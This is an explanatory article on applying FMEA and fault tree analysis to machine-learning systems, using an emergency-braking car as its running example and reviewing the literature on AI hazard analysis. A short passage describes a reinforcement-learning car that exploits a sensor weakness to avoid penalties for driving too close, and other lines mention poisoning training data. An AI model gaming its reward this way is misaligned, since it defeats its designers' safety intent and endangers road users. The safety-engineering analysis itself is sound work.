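# FMEA and fault tree analysis of AI systems: domain-specific faults and failures intrinsic to machine learning

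## How do FMEA and fault tree analysis work?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis are the standard engineering methods for working out how a system can fail and what harm would follow. In an FMEA, the analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail and traces the effects up to the whole system. In a fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from one unwanted event, such as a car failing to brake, and works down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Engineers developed both methods for hardware such as valves, relays and missiles. They now also apply them to systems that rely partly on machine learning, though it is not obvious how much of the original methods still works for these systems.

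The US armed forces described FMEA in a 1949 procedure, MIL-P-1629, which they revised in 1980. Ford introduced it to the car industry in the mid-1970s, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a short guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Fault trees began in the Minuteman missile programme. Kabir's *An overview of Fault Tree Analysis and its application* credits H.A. Watson of Bell Laboratories with inventing them in 1961, while CSIRO's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* dates the invention to 1962. Boeing was using them to design civil aircraft from 1966. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that a calculation early in the Apollo project gave a very low probability of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home. The agency therefore stopped using such estimates and relied on FMEA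 and other qualitative methods until it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### Fault, error, failure and hazard

Suppose a car has automatic emergency braking. It has a camera and a radar, either of which can detect an obstacle on its own. A computer decides when to brake, and a device called an actuator physically applies the brakes.

Suppose a solder joint inside the radar has a hairline crack. The crack is a **fault**, or underlying defect, and it stays dormant as long as the joint still conducts. Then a pothole shakes the joint open, and the radar's output shows a clear road when a lorry is stopped ahead. That wrong internal state is an **error**. If the camera detects the lorry, the car brakes despite the error. If the camera is also not working, the car does not brake. This is a **failure**, meaning the system does not deliver its intended service.

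This usage follows *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. The cause has to be adjudged because someone must decide how far back to trace it. For example, the fault could be a crack in a solder joint or the soldering process that produced the crack. The chain also nests, since a component's failure can be a fault in the larger system. A radar that stops reporting obstacles has failed, but for the car that failure is a fault, which may or may not lead to a failure of the car.

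A **failure mode** is a particular way of failing. The emergency brake, for example, can do nothing, act too late, or brake hard on an empty road. A **hazard** is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car closing on a lorry without braking. Whether anyone is hurt depends on the speed and on what the driver does. Carmakers look for hazards before there is a detailed design. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association, describes the usual procedure, in which the team rates each hazard for its severity, how often the car is exposed to the situation, and how well people could control it, then writes a safety goal to match. A violation of that goal is a natural starting point for a fault tree.

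The fault tree literature uses "fault" and "failure" differently. For Stamatelatos and colleagues, a relay that closes at the wrong moment because of a signal from upstream has a fault but has not failed. In their usage, failures are a subset of faults. Many of the "faults" in a fault tree are what Avižienis and colleagues would call component failures.

### The FMEA worksheet

In practice, an FMEA is a large table that a team fills in, with one row for each failure mode and cause. VDA describes seven steps. The team settles the scope, breaks the system into elements, assigns functions to them, asks how each function could go wrong, rates the results, makes improvements and writes up the analysis. Here is one row for the braking car, with its columns listed vertically. The ratings are invented.

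| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and function | Brake actuator: applies the brakes on command |
| Failure mode | Gives no braking force |
| Effect | Car hits the obstacle |
| Severity (S) | 9 |
| Cause | Motor bearing seizes |
| Occurrence (O) | 2 |
| Current controls | Factory test runs the actuator once |
| Detection (D) | 6 |
| Action, owner, deadline | Add a self-test at every start; actuator team; before road trials |

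The severity rating applies to the effect, and the occurrence rating applies to the cause. The detection rating depends on the controls already in place. Newcomers may misread its scale, because a 10 means that nobody can detect the problem in advance (Wheeler, 2011). In the row above, detection is rated 6 because a single factory run catches a bearing that is already stiff but misses one that will seize two winters later.

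The team then needs to know which rows to work on first. The traditional answer is the **risk priority number**:

RPN = S × O × D

Each rating is between 1 and 10, so the product lies between 1 and 1000, and a higher number is supposed to mean a greater risk. The method appeals mainly because it is easy to apply. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) acknowledges this but calls the number "seriously flawed" on technical grounds. Three rows are enough to show why.

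| Part | Failure mode and effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake actuator | Brakes hard with no command; the car behind may hit | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Brake actuator | Gives no braking force; car hits the obstacle | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
| Dashboard lamp | Flickers after start-up; driver is annoyed | 3 | 6 | 6 | 108 |

Two of these failures can kill someone and the third is a nuisance, but all three rank equally. If one team member persuades the others that the lamp's detection rating should be 7, its score rises to 126 and it moves to the top of the list.

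Multiplying the ratings is a problem because they are ordinal, which means they show order but not how large the differences are. A 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad, and multiplication treats it as if it were. *Enhanced Approach for Prioritisation of Failures in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Al-dalain, Beithou and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the method's weaknesses. The scale also has gaps. Only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000 can be the product of three ratings (11 and 997 cannot, for example), so the distance between two scores means very little.

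Practitioners knew about this problem and had a rule to work around it. Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual* (2020) compares two failure modes rated 10×8×3 and 3×8×10, which both have an RPN of 240, and notes that under the old rules a severity of 9 or 10 demanded attention whatever the RPN. That rule would flag the two actuator rows above, but it does so by overriding the RPN, so it doesn't justify the RPN itself. The joint American and German car industry handbook, which the American trade body AIAG (2019) announced in June 2019, replaces the RPN with a look-up table called Action Priority, which gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), the engineering society's own FMEA standard, introduces the same method. The RPN is still in use, and Al-dalain and colleagues present it as the measure of risk that an FMEA produces.

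Where failure data exist, an analyst can use probabilities instead of ratings. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³. Of these failures, 90% are open circuits, which do no harm because the other amplifier keeps working, and 5% are short circuits, which make the whole system fail. The remaining 5% are of various kinds, and the analyst treats them as equally serious to be safe. Each amplifier therefore contributes 10⁻⁴, and the system's probability of failing from a single cause is 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the analyst had assumed that every amplifier failure would make the system fail, the result would have been ten times higher. An FMEA that also ranks failure modes by how critical they are is called a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, or **FMECA**.

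Even so, the amplifier table has no row for both amplifiers going open-circuit together. FMEA and FMECA consider one fault at a time, so they miss combinations of faults that are harmless individually. Fault trees are designed to analyze such combinations. A different method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), covers accidents in which no part breaks.

### A fault tree for the braking car

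The analyst first chooses the **top event**, the single failure the tree will explain. In this example, it is "the car does not brake when it must". Of the three worksheet rows above, only the one about missing brake force belongs under this event. Braking with no command would need a separate tree, with different causes and often with the AND and OR gates swapped.

From the top event the analyst steps back to its immediate causes, then to the immediate causes of those. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise taking the smallest possible step each time and resisting the urge to jump to a favourite culprit. Two kinds of gate join the events. The event above an OR gate happens if any of its inputs happens; the event above an AND gate needs all of them. The events at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are **basic events**. For the car's hardware, leaving out the computer,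 the tree is small:

```
The car does not brake when it must
└── OR
    ├── No sensor detects the obstacle
    │   └── AND
    │       ├── Camera fails
    │       └── Radar fails
    └── Actuator fails
```

A **cut set** is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, and a **minimal cut set** is one from which nothing can be dropped. A procedure that Kabir describes finds them with pencil and paper. Write the top event in a table with a single row. Replace an OR gate by giving each of its inputs a separate row, and replace an AND gate by writing its inputs side by side in the same row. Here the OR gate at the top gives two rows, "no sensor detects the obstacle" and "actuator fails". The AND gate then turns the upper row into "camera fails, radar fails". No gates remain and neither row contains the other, so the minimal cut sets are

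{camera fails, radar fails} and {actuator fails}.

This is useful even without numbers. The actuator is the only part in its set, so its failure alone can disable the brakes, and an engineer with money for one improvement would look there first.

Now suppose that on each demand, meaning each occasion when the car must brake, the camera fails with probability 10⁻³, the radar with probability 10⁻³ and the actuator with probability 10⁻⁶. The probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events, and the probability of the top event is roughly the sum over the cut sets:

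P(top) ≈ (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) + 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁶

or one missed braking in half a million. The sum counts twice the case in which all three parts fail together, but that case has a probability of 10⁻¹², so the correction is invisible. Stamatelatos and colleagues regard the shortcut, known as the rare-event approximation, as accurate when the basic events have probabilities below about 0.1.

Multiplying the probabilities in the first bracket relies on a much bigger assumption, that the camera and the radar fail **independently**. This means that the radar's chance of failing is still one in a thousand when the camera has failed. If the radar instead fails in one in a hundred camera failures, the pair contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, and the top event becomes about five times as likely, even though each sensor is as reliable as before. If the two always failed together, the top event's probability would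 be about one in a thousand, and the second sensor would add no protection.

An analyst can show some dependence between failures in the tree. If both sensors run off one power supply, "power supply fails" belongs under each of them, and the table procedure then yields a new minimal cut set containing only the power supply, so its failure alone causes the top event despite the AND gate. Other shared causes are harder to foresee, such as a bad production batch, an installation mistake, or moisture that gets into both housings. Engineers call the resulting failures **common cause failures**. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with three redundant parts, each failing with probability 10⁻³. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 10⁻⁹. If just 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, it is 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times higher. With numbers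 like these, the result depends far more on the independence assumption than on the quality of the individual parts.

### Random failures and design faults

For hardware, engineers can estimate a failure probability, such as 10⁻³ for a camera, by counting failures. Nobody can predict when a particular part will corrode, crack or burn out, but across thousands of parts these **random failures** occur at a rate that engineers can measure. The usual model treats this rate, λ, as constant, which assumes that the manufacturer has removed the weak parts and that the rest have not begun to wear out. The probability of failure within a time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. In NASA's shuttle model, external leakage from one burst disk, a seal designed to rupture under pressure, had a rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which gives a probability of about 0.0055 over a 217.5-hour mission.

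A **systematic fault**, by contrast, is a mistake in the design. For example, braking software might discard radar readings whenever an internal clock rolls over to zero. Every car of that model leaves the factory with the fault, which does not change with wear, and the same conditions will trigger it in every copy. Adding a second identical computer does not help, because it will discard the same readings at the same moment. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical channels can protect against physical faults, assuming that hardware fails independently, but reproducible design faults require separately designed and built channels.

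There is also no good failure rate to put in the tree for a software fault. An engineer could try to estimate how often the triggering condition occurs, but that depends on the roads and the drivers as much as on the code, and an engineer who knew the condition well enough to count it would normally fix the fault. VDA's guide states that statistically sound failure probabilities do not exist for software functions, so a fault tree for software is mainly a qualitative tool for finding critical paths and weak points. The guide counts AI models among the software it covers, and it criticises carmakers for still typically analysing software with methods designed for hardware.

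An AI model of this kind is a **learned model**, a mathematical function that turns an input such as a camera image into an output such as "pedestrian ahead" using many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the model on many examples, often with the right answers attached, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to those answers. No programmer writes the resulting rule for what makes a shape a pedestrian, so there may be no line in it that an engineer can identify as the defect. The tree above has a basic event for a camera that goes dead, but none for a model that fails to recognise a person in the picture from a working camera.

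## What have reviews of hazard analysis for AI systems found?

A ten-page conference paper from November 2023, *Fault Tree Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, comes closest to a full survey of fault trees and FMEAs for AI. In it, Martinez, Eguia and colleagues (2023) studied how engineers use fault trees and FMECA when a system has AI components. They searched the literature, selected 24 primary sources, and sorted them by context, scope, considerations and maturity. This kind of review, called a mapping study, sorts the work in a field into categories and shows where there is little of it, but does not pool the results as a medical meta-analysis would.

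The 24 sources covered a wide range of safety-critical domains and functions, but the approaches they proposed needed more evidence from evaluations. Martinez and colleagues concluded that the field needs "pressing attention". They expect FMEA and fault tree analysis to remain the main tools for analysing failures, because supervisory authorities and independent assessors recommend or require them. They suggest that industrial guidelines could include the considerations they extracted.

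Twenty-four papers is a small number for methods this old. Morozov, Fabarisov, Vock and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, report that a brief search of one database, IEEE Xplore, found around 1,000 papers with FMEA in the title. The two searches aren't comparable in detail, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. If the 24 papers cover many different applications, few of them can be about the same one, so a second team is unlikely to have tried the first team's method on a similar system.

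The call for evaluations is probably the more important finding, because a paper can propose a new worksheet for learned models and fill it in for only one example. Finding out whether the worksheet helps would require giving the same system to two teams, one with the ordinary worksheet and one with the new one, and comparing the failures each team listed with those that later occurred in testing.

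The count of 24 also doesn't show how much of this work concerns AI itself. A team could analyse a driverless shuttle in great detail, covering its brakes, wiring and radio link, but draw the learned model as a single box marked "perception fails". The resulting fault tree would describe a system with an AI component but cover almost none of the failures that arise because the model learned its behaviour from data. The count therefore can't confirm or refute the claim that few studies analyse AI-specific risks.

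The sources would be easier to compare if they all used the same list of failure modes. *Extending the Function Failure Modes Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems* describes the existing lists as "largely domain dependent", with separate lists for electromechanical systems, computing and software. ("Domain" here means a branch of engineering, not the setting in which a system works.) The car industry's FMEA handbook from AIAG and VDA is an exception because it classifies failures by function instead of by the system's structure, so a team can use it before deciding what the parts will be. Classifying by function also suits learned models, since "detects pedestrians" is a function whether a person wrote the rule or an algorithm fitted it. But a dirty lens and a model whose training data contained no wheelchairs can both produce the failure mode "does not detect a pedestrian", and only the cause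 column shows the difference.

### Industrial automation

Morozov and colleagues listed what makes modern factories hard to analyse, then asked which established risk methods could handle those difficulties. The answer matters to manufacturers because the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires them to carry out a risk assessment before they put a machine on the European market. The directive it replaces has the same requirement.

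The review covers 95 papers up to October 2025 according to its published abstract, but 92 papers from 1995 to 2023 according to the accepted manuscript, which is the source for the details here. If nearly two more years of literature added only three papers, even this recent review mostly covers the field before 2024.

Morozov and colleagues searched four databases and found 2,199 different papers. They screened these in stages, scored the remaining papers for quality, and kept 68. Experts then recommended another 24 that the search and screening had missed, so about a quarter of the final 92 papers came from recommendations. The reviewers also measured their agreement on which papers to include and got a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each decision was simply in or out, with chance agreement of 50%, they agreed on about 78% of decisions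 (0.5 + 0.55 × 0.5).

The scoring may also have worked against new topics. A paper needed 15 of a possible 17.5 points. One point depended on how often others had cited it, and 1.5 on how well it compared its method with alternatives. Much of the work on hazard analysis of AI is recent, has no citations, and addresses problems with no alternative methods to compare. Such a paper would have needed full marks on everything else.

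The search terms matter even more for AI. The reviewers wanted accidental faults, so they excluded any paper whose abstract contained "attack", "security" or "threat". They also excluded "health", "deployment" and "development", to keep out other fields. Yet their list of the challenges that AI components pose includes errors in training data and adversarial attacks, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model go wrong. The filter would very likely have excluded a paper about attackers poisoning a factory robot's training data.

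From the remaining papers, the reviewers identified thirteen aspects of modern factories that make risk assessment difficult, and rated fifteen groups of methods against each. Here are four of the aspects and four of the methods.

| Aspect of the system | FMEA | Fault trees | STPA | Fault injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI components | Not advantageous | Not advantageous | Not advantageous | Advantageous |
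| Extensive software | Not advantageous | Not advantageous | Not advantageous | Advantageous |
| Many different kinds of part | Useful | Useful | Useful | Applicable |
| Many parts, complex structure | Applicable | Useful | Useful | Applicable |

For AI components, eleven of the fifteen groups got the lowest rating. The reviewers' tables list no paper that uses FMEA or fault trees to deal with AI components, so the reviewers had no failed attempts to report, and the first row is not a finding that these methods do not work for AI. The reviewers say that their ratings combine the literature with their background knowledge. The top rating for fault injection rests on two papers and the same background knowledge.

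It is odd that the review found no such papers, given that Martinez and colleagues had counted 24 sources by November 2023. Its narrower subject explains part of the difference, since many applications of AI are not in factories. The word filters and the scoring probably explain some of the rest. An empty cell in a review's table is therefore not strong evidence that nobody has tried a method, and it is only weak evidence that the method fails.

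Apart from their ratings, the reviewers justify their pessimism by contrasting neural networks with ordinary software. Ordinary software is deterministic and explainable, so an engineer can reason about it or test it at its extremes. If a braking routine gives the right answer at 10 metres and at 50 metres, and the code uses a simple formula for the distances between, then 30 metres is probably fine. A neural network can be right at both distances and wrong somewhere between them, and its weights have no explicit meaning.

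This is a good objection to an FMEA that has a row for every weight, because no one could trace a failure mode like "weight 4,017 is too large" to an effect. It is much weaker against an FMEA that treats the whole model as one item, or one whose rows are the steps of data collection and training. Morozov and colleagues do not distinguish between these uses when they rate the method.

They also say that engineers usually make the problem worse by assuming, in the risk assessment, that safety-critical software has no faults if it was developed under strict rules for design, testing and deployment. The reviewers doubt that this holds for the complex software of modern factories. The assumption is plainly false for a learned model, because even a very good one makes some errors on the test data, and its developers know the error rate.

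Only five of the papers in the review addressed its question about the challenges of AI components, and Morozov and colleagues summarise three of them in some detail. The first adds a supervisor to a learned controller. The designer defines a safe region, and the supervisor switches to a fixed corrective controller when necessary, without anyone having to know why the learned controller went wrong. The second is about robots trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. It specifies the properties of a dependable robot in a formal logic, models the robot's behaviour as a Markov chain (a set of states with a probability for each move between them), and uses a program to calculate how likely the robot is to violate those properties. The third sets out goals, risk events and warning indicators for machines that share a space with people, and applies them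 to a robotic arm that uses machine learning and works beside a human operator.

None of these is an FMEA or a fault tree. The first is more a way of containing hazards than of finding them, and it depends on a correct definition of the safe region, which itself requires hazard analysis.

The number of papers on a method is a poor guide to how widely companies use it. Morozov and colleagues cite a review by Huck and colleagues, who examined 183 papers on the safety of robots that work with people and analysed interviews with professionals in the field. The academic papers discussed STPA, fault trees and formal verification. The professionals mostly knew HAZOP, an older method in which a team goes through a process and asks what would happen if each quantity were "more", "less" or "too early". A method can therefore be common in journals but rare in factories. Widely used methods may also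 appear rarely in journals, since companies have little reason to publish their worksheets.

### Injected faults and real failures

Fault injection gets the best rating for AI components. An engineer deliberately puts a fault into a running system, or into a simulation of it, and observes the result. The method doesn't require a formal model of the system, which is its main advantage when the system contains a neural network. Morozov and colleagues think it may be the only option for such components. They also concede that it isn't guaranteed to reveal every failure scenario, that it takes a vast number of runs, and that engineers generally use it to verify a design rather than to assess risk.

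One family of tools simulates hardware faults. TensorFI corrupts the results of individual operations in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, and TorchFI flips single bits in the numbers that a network calculates with. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. For example, if a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which is too little to notice. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which ruins every calculation that uses it.

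Radiation and heat flip bits in computer hardware, so it is useful to know how well a car's pedestrian detector tolerates this damage. The usual test treats the trained network's output before the flip as correct and compares it with the output after. If the original network already fails to detect people in wheelchairs, both runs give the same wrong answer and the test records no problem.

Another family of tools deals more directly with faults in learning. DeepCrime can introduce 24 kinds of fault into a network's training, such as changing some of the labels, deleting part of the training data, adding noise, altering the learning rate or removing the validation set, which developers use to check a model during training. The engineer retrains the network with the fault in place and compares the result with the original. For the braking car, an engineer could relabel some pedestrians in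 the training data as background and count how many more pedestrians the new model misses. This measures how a cause changes an effect, which most FMEA rows don't do, but it only works for faults that somebody has already thought of.

Injected faults match real failures less consistently outside the model. Training and running a large model takes many processors, a network between them and layers of software that allocate the work. Jobs fail when a GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic, runs out of memory or loses its connection to the host computer, when someone sets a path incorrectly, or when two jobs compete for the same GPU. As of 2024, the common injection tools simulated none of these failures, partly because many were designed for ordinary cloud services. They were better at simulating delayed messages, crashed machines and flipped bits.

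Most tools also inject a fault into only one layer at a time, so, like FMEA, they miss combinations of faults. For example, a slow network and an outdated model might each be tolerable alone, but a single-layer test would not show their combined effect. Injected faults may also be unrealistic. Most tools for GPUs alter values in software, and a real chip under heat or radiation may not produce the same pattern of errors. Morozov and colleagues describe the same difficulty in factories, where injected faults must be realistic but samples of real faults are hard to find.

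### Frameworks from governments and companies

Organisations outside safety engineering have written their own procedures for assessing the risks of AI, usually without mentioning top events or risk priority numbers. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) mapped 16 of them, nine from government bodies, six from non-governmental organisations and one from Microsoft. They include Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute.

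The search dates from November 2022, and ten of the 16 frameworks had first appeared or last changed that year. The review therefore describes a fast-changing field as it stood before the EU adopted its AI Act and before large language models were in wide use.

Eleven of the frameworks are meant for any sector. Three are for public bodies, one is for products that children use, and one is for British healthcare. None is specifically for vehicles, aircraft or factories. Six cover every stage of a system's life, and seven do not specify the stages. Eleven name the principles they aim to protect, and ten of those include reliability and safety, alongside fairness, transparency and similar concerns. Almost all of them consider hazards, who is exposed to them and how vulnerable those people are. Only two consider risks connected with mitigation. This is a serious omission, because a countermeasure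 can introduce new hazards. For example, a more sensitive emergency brake will miss fewer pedestrians but stop more often for shadows.

Xia and colleagues excluded academic papers because they wanted frameworks that people were using, and they judged that the papers either discussed those same frameworks or gave too little detail on how to assess a risk. This is reasonable for their purpose, but the review therefore omits the journals and conferences where researchers publish most fault trees and FMEAs. An absence of fault trees among the 16 frameworks would not show that nobody draws them for AI. Xia and colleagues also note that it is unclear how effective the frameworks are. Martinez and colleagues made much the same complaint about the engineering methods a few months later.

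The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for building and governing AI, recommends fault trees for tracing how small ethical failures lead to a large one. For example, the top event might be that a bank's model refuses loans unfairly, and the analyst would work down from there to the causes. The catalogue warns that the tree becomes complex for a large system, which may involve many such events and gates, and that it can hardly capture time. One might add that a gate needs inputs that are either true or false, and ethical events are harder to state that way than "the actuator fails".

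### FMEA of AI and AI for FMEA

A search for "artificial intelligence" and "FMEA" returns two largely separate literatures. The first is about analyzing how AI systems can fail. A worksheet row might list a pedestrian detector as the item and "misses a person at dusk" as the failure mode. The second is about using AI to help do the analysis. For example, a language model might suggest how a water pump with no software could fail.

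The second literature, on using AI to carry out hazard analysis, has its own reviews. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) covers ways to improve FMEA with AI and with ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the things in a field and how they relate. Its reference list includes a 1993 paper on an FMEA expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists, and a more recent paper that uses automated machine learning to improve FMEAs in the agricultural machinery industry. For fault trees, *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models use them to track and analyse malfunctions in other systems.

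Keywords do not distinguish papers that analyze the hazards of AI systems from papers that use AI to perform hazard analysis. The paper by Martinez and colleagues lists artificial intelligence, FMEA, FMECA, FTA, reliability analysis and safety, all of which would also suit a paper about a chatbot that drafts worksheets for pumps. A reviewer has to read at least the abstract to tell which kind a paper is. Anyone who only counts search results will greatly overestimate how much hazard analysis of AI exists.

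Morozov and colleagues also mix the two within a single review. They treat machine learning both as something that makes factories hard to analyse and as a method for analysing them, for example by predicting failures from sensor data. They note that an earlier review by Bolbot and colleagues did not cover AI methods for risk assessment, again meaning AI as the analyst's tool. In their table, they rate machine learning second only to fault injection as a way to deal with AI components. The only paper they list in support is the one on the supervisor with the safe region, which is a way to constrain a learned controller. It does not show that a learned model is good at assessing another learned model's risks.

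Some papers cover both the use of AI for hazard analysis and the hazard analysis of AI systems. For example, a language model could draft the FMEA of a pedestrian detector, but it might leave out the same failures that the detector's developers overlooked. Whether it does so has to be studied separately, because success at listing the failure modes of pumps would not answer that question.

The reviews differ so much in what they counted that their totals cannot be added together or compared.

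| Review | Date | What it counted | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Search in November 2022 | 16 risk assessment frameworks from governments, NGOs and industry | How researchers use FMEA or fault trees on AI; whether the frameworks prevent harm |
| Martinez and colleagues | Published November 2023 | 24 primary sources on fault trees and FMECA for systems with AI components | Whether the analyses catch hazards that an ordinary one would miss; anything later than 2023 |
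| Morozov and colleagues | Papers up to October 2025 | 95 papers on risk methods for industrial automation | Whether FMEA and fault trees fail on AI components; how models fail under attack |
| *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* | Published November 2025 | Work that uses AI and ontologies to improve FMEA | How AI systems themselves fail |

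## How does a domain-specific fault differ from a failure intrinsic to a learned model?

A **domain-specific fault** comes from the application, its equipment or its setting, and would exist even if the system contained no learned model. An **intrinsic failure** happens because the system learned its behaviour from data instead of following written rules. A safety team that knows cameras, brakes and wiring can analyse domain-specific faults with its existing methods, but those methods may not help much with intrinsic failures.

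Two tests help tell them apart. The **replacement test** is whether the fault would remain if hand-written code did the model's job. The **transfer test** is whether the fault would appear if engineers used the same kind of model in another field, such as reading X-rays. The results for four faults of the braking car are below.

| | Appears in other fields | Does not appear in other fields |
|---|---|---|
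| **Remains with hand-written code** | Memory error in the processor | Road dirt on the camera lens |
| **Disappears with hand-written code** | Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs | Pedestrians missed at night because most training images show daytime |

Road dirt on a camera is a fault specific to driving. It degrades the image for any program that uses the camera, but X-ray machines are not exposed to it. A memory error can corrupt any program in any field. The model misses pedestrians at night because of its training images. Hand-written code has no training images, though it might also miss people in the dark for other reasons, such as a badly chosen brightness threshold. A model is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence scores imply. For example, about 80% of the objects it detects with a score of 0.8 should be real. Hand-written code can also be wrong about something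 its author never imagined, but it does not usually output a confidence score of 97% with the wrong answer.

The replacement test matters more because it shows whether the usual methods already cover a fault. Ordinary hardware analysis covers the memory error, for example, even though that error is not specific to driving. The transfer test shows where to look for help. A carmaker can ask its own mechanics how lenses get dirty, but the people who know most about overconfidence may never have worked on a car.

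The result of the transfer test also depends on how the analyst words the fault. "Misses pedestrians at night" is specific to roads, but the same fault can be described as "misses cases that are rare in the training data", which applies to every field that uses machine learning. The narrow wording is more useful for collecting the missing images, and the broad one for drawing up a checklist for the next project.

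### Does machine learning have failure modes of its own?

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) argued that machine learning has its own faults but not its own failure modes. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, requires analyses such as FMEA. Researchers had already catalogued the faults of neural networks, in works that date from 2007, before deep learning was common. Salay and colleagues thought that some of these faults only appeared to be specific to neural networks. For example, a neuron randomly changing its connections is a conventional fault in the software that runs the network, because a neuron is just a set of numbers in a computer's memory.

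Other faults are specific to machine learning, such as a wrong or incomplete training set, a faulty learning algorithm, or a faulty network topology (the way the network's parts connect). Salay and colleagues argue that these faults can only raise the model's error rate, and that the resulting failure is an incorrect output for some input. Ordinary software mostly fails in the same way. They concluded that failure analysis is no different for a learned component and that the standard's existing recommendations apply, although they wanted new tools for finding the faults.

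In reinforcement learning, a car that loses points for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it cannot register how close it is. This hazard may be unique to machine learning, but an engineer can trace it to a fault in the reward function.

This argument is also convenient for a team filling in an FMEA worksheet, because the team can keep its row for a missed pedestrian and add new causes to it.

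However, "incorrect output" is a very broad failure mode. The brake actuator needed separate rows for braking without a command and for not braking at all, because these have different effects that a single row for "actuator does the wrong thing" would have hidden.

A braking routine's output is wrong if it differs from the programmer's specification. A model that learns to recognize pedestrians may have nothing to check its output against, because nobody has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and colleagues raised this problem, and Salay and Czarnecki (2018) estimated how much it matters in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They judged which of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends would still work, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones.

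| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but nobody can interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

These scores are two researchers' judgements, and they rated the two obstacles separately, though a pedestrian detector usually has both. Still, losing half of the methods is serious for a standard that relies on them.

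The objection is weaker against the claim about failure modes. Anyone who looks at a photograph of a woman crossing the road can see that "no pedestrian" is wrong, even without a specification. It is harder to judge borderline cases, such as a life-size poster or a man almost hidden behind a bus, and to show in advance that the model will be right about everything else. Partial specifications help a little. One suggestion in the 2017 paper is to reject any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall.

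A camera that fails once in a thousand demands does so largely at random, whereas a learned model tends to be wrong repeatedly about the same kinds of input. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the frames that show a pedestrian, and the car brakes if it detects the person in any of ten successive frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the detector instead misses every frame of some pedestrians, perhaps those in wheelchairs, and they make up 1% of the total, the error rate per frame is the same but the car fails to brake for one pedestrian in a hundred.

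Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, studied this problem with a supplier of systems that track drivers' gaze. The simulator that generated the eye images produced very few with the head turned far to one side. A network could therefore do well on average in tests and still be unsafe whenever the driver turned to look out of the window.

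Their method, HUDD, takes the images that a network got wrong and calculates how much each neuron contributed to each wrong answer. It then groups images with similar patterns of contribution, so that an engineer can look at a group and guess what its images have in common. Their experiments sorted between 506 and 5,371 misjudged images, and the best number of groups was between 11 and 20. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, 2023) compared 99 ways of grouping such images. The best one produced groups that each showed almost exclusively one failure scenario, even when that scenario was rare.

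Machine-learning researchers call such a group an error slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines it as a part of the data that is coherent enough for a person to interpret and whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold. In *CB-SLICE* (2026), "failure mode" means the shared problem behind a slice. A failure mode described this way is more useful in an FMEA than "incorrect output", because an engineer who reads "misses people in wheelchairs" knows which images to collect, and the safety team knows who is at risk.

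Salay's later work also uses finer categories. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) pointed out that missing a distant car may be harmless while missing a nearby one may not be, so they analysed patterns of wrong outputs over time. For example, a detector might miss something within 20 metres in at least 30% of the moments in a drive. They paired each pattern with a situation in which it causes a crash, such as a car waiting to turn left that fails to detect an oncoming vehicle for several frames and pulls out. A worksheet that listed only "incorrect output" would not distinguish this from a single missed frame.

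**A failure intrinsic to a learned model has no faulty line of code to fix.** According to *PRUNE* (2025), faults are harder to locate in a neural network than in an ordinary program. A small repair can also have large side effects, because changing even one weight can affect a network's output globally (*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, 2021). The evaluation of a repair tool such as *Arachne* (2019) therefore counts the inputs the tool breaks as well as those it fixes.

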